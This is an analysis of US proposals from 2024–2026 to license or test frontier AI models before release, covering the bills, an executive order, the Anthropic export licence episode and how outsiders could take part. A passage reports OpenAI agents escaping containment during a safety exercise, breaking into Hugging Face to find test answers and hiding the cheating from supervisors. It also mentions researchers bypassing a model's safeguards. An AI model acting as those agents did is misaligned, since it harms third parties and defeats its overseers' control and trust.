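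## License and testing bills written out in full, 2024–2025

Between March 2024 and September 2025, an advocacy group and two groups of senators wrote complete legislative texts, with the definitions, deadlines and penalties that the 2023 framework lacked. The advocacy group's act was the most demanding of the three, and the only one that let an official inside the agency challenge the agency's decisions as not cautious enough. It had no sponsor in Congress when it came out. The two Senate bills would have given officials considerable power over developers but would have given outsiders almost no formal role in how officials used it.

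### The model act: four tiers and four permits

The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to pass the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, and in spring 2024 it drafted its own bill. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page from March, describes the draft as matching one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories. The center announced the draft to the press on April 9 in its *Release* (2024). A LessWrong post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quoted Politico Pro's remark that the draft was "so far without any congressional sponsors".

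The act would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under an administrator whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms (section 4(a)). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, mostly approved of the text but thought it left too much for the agency to decide. Under section 4(b), he noted, senior officials could not own AI-related stocks, have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. He worried that these conflict-of-interest rules might be too harsh. They would keep out some of the people best able to judge a laboratory's claims, although the agency could hire faster than most agencies and pay 150 percent of base salary in many posts.

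The act sorts AI systems into four tiers. At first, a system would count as *low-concern* if its final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in President Biden's executive order. Its developer would probably have no obligations to the agency. A *medium-concern* system is one with a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose a major security risk. Its developer would register the training plan in advance, test the system every month, and stop training if the system scored 80 percent on any of several benchmarks (section 7). A *high-concern* system either has such a capability or is at or very near the frontier, and its developer would need permits (section 8).

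Jon Ossoff had asked Altman and then Brad Smith whether a license law should cover the most powerful models of the day or every model above some level of danger. Under this definition, the act covers both. The number of permit holders would therefore grow as dangerous capabilities became cheaper to develop, and the newest models would always need permits, even if nobody had yet shown that they were dangerous.

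The agency would have a year to define the fourth tier, *extremely high-concern* systems, and 30 months to write the conditions for deploying them (section 9). It would have to consider whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its makers intend, and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thought no system powerful enough for this tier could meet such conditions, so the tier would work as a ban until somebody invented better methods.

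A developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for its hardware, the training run, holding the weights and deployment. Each permit would apply to particular machines, a particular system or a particular group of users, and a substantial change would require a new application. The agency would have 60 days for each application, so applying for all four permits in sequence could take up to 240 days, though a company could perhaps file some together. Developers of specialised systems, such as those for fraud detection or weather forecasting, could use a form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz objected that this shortcut relies on the developer's stated purpose for a system, although the danger depends on its capabilities.

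Three-judge panels, drawn at random from the agency's "AI Judges" (who are human), would score and decide the applications with help from private technical evaluators (section 10). For a training permit, the criteria include how well the developer has specified the system's maximum capabilities, explained why they are safe, and planned for results that differ from its forecast. For a deployment permit, they include evidence that the system is aligned, a plan for shutting it down, and the risk that it could help make biological weapons or spread by itself.

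Critics have nothing to test when a model is licensed before it exists. The act's training criteria partly address this problem, since there would at least be a forecast. The panel would also consider the company's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", so the microbiologist from the earlier examples could compare the company's predictions about its last model with her own test results, but only if she could see those predictions.

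The panel could also weigh the applicant's reputation. Mowshowitz concluded that a company could follow every rule and still be denied a permit, and he gave Elon Musk as an example of someone a hostile administration might refuse. He is right about the risk, but the same discretion would make a critic's evidence more relevant, because officials judging reputation would have more reason to consider a company's broken promises than officials working through a checklist.

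### An official to speak for the public

A company that lost could go to an appeal board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to court (section 11). Mowshowitz objected that giving several chances makes sense in criminal courts, where the worst mistake is convicting an innocent person, but not at an AI agency, where the worst mistake is approving a dangerous model. He would have made the first test easier and dropped the repeated attempts.

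Jules Robins, the one reader who answered Mowshowitz's public request to read the bill, noticed a provision that partly answers this complaint. It would give a second official in the agency legal standing to contest decisions if the agency's head was not cautious enough. This official is presumably the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, a post Robins also mentions. If so, the act would have created an official to oppose the companies, which none of the 2023 plans had done.

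Many American states have a similar public office that represents electricity and gas customers before the utility commission when prices are set. A deputy of this kind would not have to prove that a model had harmed her personally, which is the hardest step for an outsider who wants to sue. She would hear of applications when they arrived and would have a salary and perhaps a staff, whereas an outside group would have to raise money for lawyers. But she would choose her own cases and work for the agency whose decisions she contested. Robins also worried that confidentiality rules would stop her. The microbiologist could send her test results to the deputy but might never find out whether the deputy had used them.

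It is less clear whether the microbiologist could also act for herself. Mowshowitz describes no way for an outsider to become a party to an application. He skipped the rulemaking provisions in sections 5 and 6 because he thought they were probably boilerplate, and relied on a summary by Gemini, Google's chatbot. According to that summary, the administrator could update technical definitions and expedite certain rules, and Congress could review and disapprove them. Section 553 of the APA covers a new agency unless Congress provides otherwise, so outsiders would normally have been able to comment on the scoring criteria, perhaps often, since the agency would update them at least once a year. A power to expedite rules could shorten the comment period or remove it.

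Section 14 of the act would have given people harmed by an AI system a broad right to sue. It combines a duty of care with strict liability, joint liability among the companies responsible, and possible punitive damages, and developers could not argue in their defense that the harm was unforeseeable. Mowshowitz, who supports liability in principle, suspected that this went too far. Like Hawley's lawsuits, the right to sue would help only after someone had been harmed.

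Outsiders would have the least influence over the act's emergency powers (section 16). The president could declare an emergency of up to a year, or longer if Congress agreed, over an AI-related threat to national security. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt all frontier development. Because the APA does not apply to the president personally, nobody could use it to challenge the declaration, although someone with standing might still challenge the administrator's resulting orders. Mowshowitz disliked states of emergency but could think of no better way to stop a system that had to be stopped at once, and he asked his readers to suggest one.

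Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole act "abjectly unconstitutional" because he considered its permits a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. The drafters seem to have expected a court challenge. They included a clause asking judges who found part of the act unconstitutional to "amend that portion" to reduce security risks as far as the Constitution permits. Judges often read a statute narrowly to avoid striking it down, but they generally consider rewriting one to be Congress's job.

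A year later, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) presented a successor, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which bases permits on independent private audits. Auditors would do much of the technical work that the 2024 version assigned to a government panel and its evaluators, so the agency would need to hire fewer experts. But outsiders would have even less claim to an auditor's attention than to an official's, because the APA gives them no right to appear before a private firm.

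### The Romney bill: a veto without a waiting period

Mitt Romney of Utah introduced the first complete Senate bill for reviewing frontier models on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before he retired and the 118th Congress ended. His cosponsors were Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, went to the Commerce Committee and expired with that Congress. The bill is careful, but after that it could serve only as a model for other senators.

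The bill would establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a new under secretary who must have national security experience and would be appointed by the president with the Senate's consent (section 4(d)). The office would coordinate with eight named agencies, including the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and NIST, the federal standards laboratory, each of which would lend it at least one employee. The bill authorises $50 million for the office. It has no conflict-of-interest rules, so only the general ethics laws for federal employees would apply.

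The bill would cover a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if it was either broadly capable or designed for work on biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or cyber capabilities (section 3(3)). The office could not change the threshold. At least every two years, the commerce secretary would send Congress any recommended changes, based on what models could do. Critics of the threshold could therefore write to the secretary or their senators, but they would have no proposed rule to comment on.

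The definition also requires that the model be "accessible to users in the United States", a condition the drafters may not have thought through. An unreleased model is accessible to no users, so under a literal reading the review before release would never apply. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, because it would make the rest of the bill pointless. But the condition would still exempt from review any model that a company keeps for its own use or offers only abroad.

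The office would also supervise hardware. Owners of data centers able to perform more than about 10^20 operations per second would have to report the centers' locations and ownership (section 8(a)). Sellers of export-controlled advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their foreign customers and those customers' ultimate owners (section 5(b)(1)). These rules would make it harder for a foreign laboratory to train a powerful model on American machines undetected, one of the ways Kapoor and Narayanan had expected developers to evade a license.

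The review starts with a test that the office designs and the company runs. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, called it a "take-home test". It covers only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and section 5(c)(1)(D) bars the under secretary from requiring it for any others. The office would compare what people can do with the model against a *baseline*, defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to any covered frontier model. Because the baseline excludes all covered models, a company could not defend a new model by showing that a competitor's covered model already gave the same help. It could still point to a textbook or Wikipedia, as Guha and colleagues did when they compared chatbots with web browsing.

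The company would submit the results with a written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The under secretary "may initiate a review" and must finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice (section 5(d)). Officials would score the results against standardised rubrics, decide whether the company had done enough to reduce the risks, and could ask for further materials. If the remaining risk to national security was too high, the under secretary could prohibit deployment (section 5(e)). Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations would cost up to $1 million a day (section 9).

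Whether this amounts to a license depends on what the company may do during the review. In effect, section 9 forbids deploying a model that the under secretary "has prohibited", and no other section explicitly tells a company to wait until a review is over. A company that had run the test and filed its notice could argue that it was free to release the model the next day. The commerce secretary could close this gap with regulations on timing, which section 8(e) allows. Without them, the office would have to use its veto quickly, because it could not withdraw a model whose weights were already online. The bill also lacks an equivalent of revocation, because the under secretary would have no express power to reopen a review that had ended in the company's favour if someone discovered a new danger.

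### One company's rights, and one critic's

After a prohibition, the under secretary would have to explain the refusal, and the company could ask for a new review, which officials must prioritize and finish within 90 days. The company could also appeal to the commerce secretary, who would have 90 days to review the decision. That appeal would stay inside the department, and the secretary is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss at will. Section 5(e)(4) lets the secretary confirm or change the determination "as the Secretary considers appropriate". It sets no test for this, so the secretary could reverse a technical finding for political reasons. The public might not know that the company had appealed.

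The bill has no provision for hearings, intervenors, public comment or the publication of applications. It directs the office to write procedures that protect companies' proprietary or sensitive information (section 5(a)(6)) but does not require it to publish anything. Congress would receive the scoring rubrics and an annual report on the number of reviews and their outcomes (section 4(g)), and a committee could release either. The public might therefore learn how many deployments the office had prohibited without learning which models were involved.

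The microbiologist would face a difficulty before any question of secrecy arose, even though biological weapons are one of the bill's five risks and she has evidence about them. Suppose she learns of the new model from a press report and sends the office her tests of its predecessor. Under section 5(d)(2), officials assess the results of the evaluation "conducted by the person" who wants to deploy the model, then decide whether the safeguards are sufficient "based on" that assessment. They may ask the company for more materials, but no clause invites evidence from anyone else. If the under secretary prohibited the model because of her tests, the company's lawyers could argue that he had gone outside the evidence Congress told him to use. A careful official would probably use her letter only as a reason to ask the company harder questions.

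The APA would add little. Because the bill does not call for a hearing, the APA's rules for trial-type hearings would not apply, and a decision based on the company's test results would nearly fit the exception for decisions that rest on tests. If the under secretary chose not to review a model at all, a court would probably leave that choice to him, as the Supreme Court left enforcement decisions to agencies in *Heckler v. Chaney*.

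Her best opportunity would come in the first year, when the office had to issue regulations for the whole review process (section 5(f)). Section 553 would normally require it to take comments on them, and LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes that the same default applies to binding definitions. The office would have some room to avoid this. The standards for testing during training are "required standards" in section 5(b) but "guidance" in section 4(e), which lists the office's functions, and agencies need not take comments on nonbinding guidance. The evaluation and the rubrics, which would decide most cases, are not clearly regulations either, and officials would have a good reason to treat them as something else if they wanted to keep the details of a pathogen test from the public.

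### A reporting rule that went to public comment

On September 11, 2024, three months before Romney introduced his bill, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule on frontier AI and requested comments. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies developing the most powerful models, or building the computing clusters to train them, to report to the government every quarter. This was registration rather than licensing, because officials could not have refused a report.

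The Bureau of Industry and Security based the rule on Biden's executive order of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry. That act exempts its own regulations from the APA, but the same section separately requires that the public normally get at least 30 days to comment on a regulation. A licensing bill could add a similar requirement in one sentence, which would apply even if a court classed the subject as a foreign affairs function.

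The Bureau took comments for a month, and commenters did not have to show that they were building a model or that the rule would harm them. The Americans for Prosperity foundation filed a comment opposing the rule, and a researcher who wanted stricter reporting could have filed one too.

Trump's repeal of Biden's order, not either side's comments, decided the matter by removing the proposal's stated basis. The Center for American Progress notes that he had promised the repeal in his campaign. The comments remained on the public record, but there was no rule left to improve. A statutory reporting duty would have lasted longer, because a president cannot revoke an act of Congress, though he can leave it unenforced. The Romney bill therefore offered a more durable basis for reporting than the rule did, but it gave the public less say.

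### Hawley and Blumenthal return with a testing program

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, in the Senate on September 29, 2025, two years after their framework. The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (section 5(a)). Developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and give the secretary whatever the secretary requested, which could include source code, training data and model weights (section 4(a)). Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum (section 4(b) and (c)). Romney's bill set $1 million a day as the maximum penalty.

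The Energy Department is a sensible choice for some of this work. Its laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, so they have cleared staff, secure buildings and some of the world's largest computers. The department is less obviously suited to assessing all the harms in the senators' definition of an "adverse AI incident" (section 3(2)). The definition includes loss of control, deception by the system, and weaponization by an adversary, but also a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which trade unions and civil-liberties groups know more about than weapons scientists do.

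The program would offer "standardized and classified testing", in which teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to defeat a model's safeguards, and would give each company a formal report on the risks and safety measures (section 5(b)). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the program as forcing developers to submit their models for government testing before release. The senators very likely intended this, but the bill does not define what counts as taking part or require a model to pass the tests.

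If the program finds that a new model gives detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, the company receives a report of the finding. If the company has answered every request for materials, it is in compliance and may release the model. The energy secretary has no power to refuse, so the bill creates neither a license nor approval before release, as strictly defined. He could still delay a release by continuing to request material he considered necessary, because a company could not deploy the model until it had supplied that material. Using requests this way would amount to a veto that Congress had not openly given him, and critics who wanted him to do so would have no procedure for asking.

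The bill goes further than Romney's in one respect, because it covers developers that take steps to start a training run. The program could therefore test a model intended only for internal use. This matters because loss of control can happen inside a laboratory as well as after a release.

Compared with the 2023 framework, most of what the senators had promised to people outside the government is gone.

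| | 2023 framework | S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | An independent oversight body | The energy secretary |
| Permission | A license, though with unclear legal force | None; developers must take part in testing in order to deploy |
| Models covered | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for risky uses | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
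| Public database of models and incidents | Yes | No |
| Independent researchers | Access to data for evaluating models | Classified outside assessments, where feasible |
| Lawsuits by people harmed | Yes | No |
| State attorneys general | Congress to consider a role | No role |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Yes | None beyond general federal law |

The loss of the public database matters most to critics, because it was the only provision that might have let them learn about a model in time to respond. The bill does not require companies to report incidents even to the government, and it defines incidents only so that testers can estimate their likelihood. Hawley may have moved the right to sue to another bill for tactical reasons, since he pursued a duty of care for AI companies in separate legislation. There is no such explanation for dropping the conflict-of-interest rules, which cost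 nothing and which Hawley had justified in 2023 as a guard against industry capturing a regulator. Capture may be less of a danger in a program that cannot refuse a license, but the testers would still decide how alarming a report to write about a company that might later employ them.

The bill provides for outside assessments "to maintain transparency and reliability" but requires them to be classified (section 5(b)(3)). Classified assessments can make the results more reliable, since a second team may catch what the first one missed, but they can make the program more transparent only to people with security clearances. A microbiologist cleared by the department might do useful work as an assessor, but she could not publish her findings, and a colleague without a clearance could not check them. Secrecy is reasonable for a test of whether a model helps make pathogens. It is hard to see why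 a study of the labour market should be secret, and the bill does not distinguish between the two.

### Advice to Congress, and a seven-year limit

Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed a license in 2023, proposed a program in 2025 to collect the evidence for one. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and would update it at least once a year (section 5(c)). The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements" based on the test results, and suggest whether to create a new agency or an office in an existing one. The program would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalization (section 5(b)(8)).

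This order of events fits Amodei's warning about immature tests and Carpenter and Ezell's suggestion that lighter rules could come before an approval system. But if the department took its full 90 days to start the program, it would have only about nine months to test the first models before it had to recommend a permanent system. The first plan would probably rest on a handful of models, and the later updates would be more useful.

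The public's influence would come through Congress, which would receive the plans and could hold hearings on them. Whether outsiders could read the plans would depend on how much the department classified. The plans would have to cover many subjects, including civil liberties and economic competition. The secretary could also recommend how members of the public should take part in a future licensing system, but would not be required to.

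Outsiders would also have little to comment on, because the bill does not require the secretary to write regulations for the program. The only rule it mentions is a new definition of the systems it covers, which could take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it (section 3(1)(B)). Such a resolution needs a majority in both houses and normally the president's signature, so the threshold would be as hard to change as any other law, even as the computation needed for a given capability continued to fall. The Center for AI Policy's model act, by contrast, would have required the agency to review its thresholds every September.

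The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it (section 5(d)), but the ban on deploying a model without taking part in the program would not expire with it. Read literally, the bill would forbid every release of a large model once the program closed, because nobody could take part in it. Courts would be unlikely to enforce that, but companies would want Congress to correct the wording, and supporters of a permanent system could use the deadline to press for one.

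Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, reused the testing program from S. 2938 in her 2025 and 2026 drafts of a general AI law. One draft has a title called "Risk-based framework for AI systems", whose three sections cover definitions, the obligation to participate and its penalties, and the evaluation program. They have the same headings, in the same order, as S. 2938's operative sections. The draft also contains titles on children's online safety and on AI companions for minors. Including the testing program in such a large package would improve its chance of reaching a vote but make a hearing devoted to its details less likely. S. 2938 also remained pending, and its supporters pressed for a vote on it in 2026.

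## Approval before release in 2026: the executive order and two bills

Neither Romney's bill nor S. 2938 had become law when the executive branch began to review frontier models on its own authority. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review. Ten days later, his commerce secretary required a license for two of Anthropic's models under an export law that exempts officials from nearly all of the APA. That autumn, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, members of Congress proposed two very different bills that would require government review before release.

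### The order of June 2

Trump was due to sign a stronger version on May 21. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The main provisions are in section 3 of the White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross that threshold.

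The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework by August 1, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development is covered. It could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," and work with officials to choose which partners should get this early access.

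Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer may therefore decline to take part and release its model anyway. But the disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves the authority that other laws give to departments, so officials who wanted to compel a company could still look for a power in those laws. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "voluntary in form" but also the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release.

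The order does not require the agencies to publish the framework or take comments on it. The APA probably doesn't either, since section 553 exempts policy statements and the nonbinding framework appears to be one. The benchmarks are classified, and a company's access agreement can include nondisclosure terms. Officials may share their assessments with researchers "as appropriate", which lets them choose the researchers. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The microbiologist from the earlier examples would have a more basic problem, because the threshold measures only cyber capabilities. The order would not cover a model that gave excellent help with pathogens but was mediocre at hacking.

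### Eighteen days with a license

Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking ability. On June 9, a week after the order, the company released a public version with cybersecurity safeguards, called Fable 5. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

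Then researchers reported a way around the safeguards. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly raised the problem with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing them.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it, until further notice, to get an individual license before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or the newest Mythos model, Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The export restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company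 could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. Commerce uses such letters to tell one exporter that certain transactions need a license, and has often sent them to chip companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the government does not publish the letters and that they often come before broader, published restrictions. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

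Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require a license where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considered both applications novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Its export bureau had also advised, in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely without receiving the technology or source code is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, so the bill's sponsors presumably thought the bureau lacked that authority.

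### Why the public had no say

Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts officials who administer the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from most of the APA. The exemption covers notice and comment (section 553), formal hearings (554), the right to appear and to get reasons for a refusal (555), a licensee's right to notice before revocation (558), and review in court (701 to 706).

Congress has exempted export controls from most of the APA since 1949. Controls follow foreign policy, which can change overnight, and an exporter who read about a proposed ban in the Federal Register could ship the goods before it took effect. The same reasoning applies to an urgent order against a model with a known bypass, because people could keep using the model during a month of comments. It applies poorly to the general standards officials use to decide which models are too dangerous to export, because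 taking longer to settle those standards does not let anything out of the country.

The exemption does not cover civil penalties or enforcement of the rules against foreign boycotts. Anthropic could therefore have had a trial-type hearing if Commerce had tried to fine it, but not when Commerce imposed the license. The Freedom of Information Act still applies because section 4821 does not list it, but the export law separately makes license applications confidential unless the secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest.

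The 2018 act does give the public one chance to comment. Under section 4817 of the U.S. Code, the process for identifying an emerging technology must "include a notice and comment period". The next subsection lets the secretary place interim controls on technology identified this way, for example by informing one person that a license is required. Commerce can argue that interim controls are meant for cases with no time for comments. Critics can reply that the controls apply only to technology that has already gone through that process, including the comment period. The critics' reading is closer to the text, but it would make interim controls useless against a danger nobody had foreseen.

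In a June 18 letter, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had completed the public notice process and, if not, on what basis it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained on sale. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the department's export control letters do not necessarily go through the interagency review that license applications receive, according to S&P Global (2026). His statement explained why the State, Defense and Energy departments had not had to sign off, but not why the public had no chance to comment.

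The exemption from court review makes the comment requirement hard to enforce. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, arguing partly that it went beyond the statute. Courts can sometimes hear that claim even where the APA does not apply, but the plaintiff has to show that officials plainly exceeded their powers, not just that they decided badly. Legion could point to an injury because its developers had lost a tool they used, but someone who thought the models too dangerous to restore would have had no comparable injury.

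Commerce eased its controls in stages. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, citing "significant progress" in talks with the company, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list consisted of roughly 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, according to Lau and colleagues. Reddie writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that it also covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On June 30, after Anthropic had added a safeguard against the bypass, Commerce withdrew the controls entirely, which left little for a court to strike down. Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate".

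For those 18 days the United States had a frontier AI license that officials could refuse, and outsiders had fewer rights in the process than under any of the bills proposed since 2023. The episode also changed how the voluntary framework worked in practice. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of vetted organizations, at the White House's request. Altman told staff in a leaked memo that this was not the company's preferred method. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Because he can send another letter, companies have a strong reason to volunteer.

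### The breach that the bills respond to

In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They then tried to hide the cheating from their human supervisors.

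Sponsors of both bills cited the breach or the alarm that followed it. But the breach happened during a company's own testing, and a law that applies only when a company seeks to release a model does not control that testing. The two bills differ most in how they address testing before release.

### Sanders and Casar: a ban, a pause and a department

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each said they would halt or delay work if a model went beyond what they could manage safely.

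*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, proposes to prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of AI experts would give the agency scientific and technical advice. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

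After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its final approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This would be a full license. Unlike the order and the Romney bill, it would also cover development, because the agency would monitor a model from the time the company submitted its plans. If Congress had passed the bill before July, an official might have been watching when OpenAI's agents left their test environment.

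The bill's reach would depend largely on its definition of superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, the term covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, as well as one capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people would expect superintelligence to mean more than matching humans, and some companies would say that their best models already come close to doing that. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design biological weapons or to deceive people.

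The bill would therefore ban some models outright and leave the rest to the department, and the officials who decided which models were banned would have more power than those who reviewed applications. A company that disagreed with its model's classification would have billions of dollars at stake and would almost certainly sue. An outsider who thought the department had wrongly classified a model as ordinary would need a way to raise the issue. The microbiologist would have relevant evidence, because a model that gives real help with pathogens has one of the precursor characteristics.

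The summary doesn't mention hearings, intervenors, published applications or citizen suits, though a one-page summary might well omit them. If the bill has no such provisions, outsiders would have only the APA's defaults, chiefly the chance to comment on the department's rules.

The comment period on those first rules would be unusually important, because the pause would last until the rules were in place. Companies would want the rules quickly, while supporters of the pause would gain from delay. A long, technical comment would make an argument about safety and also prolong the pause, because the agency would have to answer it. The department might face heavy pressure to claim "good cause" and skip public comment. If a court later struck the rules down, the pause might even resume, depending on how Congress had worded its end.

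The agency's head would probably be a cabinet secretary, so the sponsors gave up the formal independence that Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted in 2023. A president who opposed the pause could appoint a secretary to write weak rules quickly. Trump, who told the United Nations the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, would be an obvious example.

Sanders said in announcing the bill that the American people and people throughout the world must determine the future of humanity. The bill lets voters make one such decision through Congress, a ban on building superintelligence. A hearing on each model matters less to those who accept the ban. But for models short of superintelligence, the only advisers from outside the government that the sponsors mention are a board of AI experts.

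Some supporters of the bill work at the companies it would restrain. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report, quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for pressing Congress to act but preferred "a more measured approach". Employees could be valuable sources for the department because they may know about a failed test before any regulator does, but a board of outside experts would not necessarily hear from them.

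### Gottheimer and Lawler: thirty days at the NSA

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act on September 18 and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. "This isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation," Gottheimer said, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The same report says some researchers object to calling the agents in the July breach "rogue", because they were working towards a goal that people had set.

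The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer could then generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

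This is approval before release, except that a company may proceed if officials miss the deadline. American merger law is similar. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and may then proceed unless officials act. The proposed deadline protects companies against the open-ended delay that S. 2938 would permit. Companies would also have to wait during the review, a point Romney's bill left unclear.

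A missed deadline would have the same effect as an approval, even though no official had decided that the model was safe. Developers update their models constantly, so the NSA's workload would depend on what Commerce counted as a substantial modification. A narrow definition would let companies make important changes without review. A broad one could require more reviews than the NSA could finish in time, and the models hardest to assess would be the most likely to be released without a completed review.

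The deadline also gives outsiders almost no time to take part. Even the simplest nuclear licensing hearings would probably outlast the review, and a normal 30-day comment period would take up all of the NSA's first period. An outsider could influence a particular decision only if her evidence was ready before the company filed. She could do that if she had tested the previous model, as the microbiologist has, and if the government announced that a review had begun.

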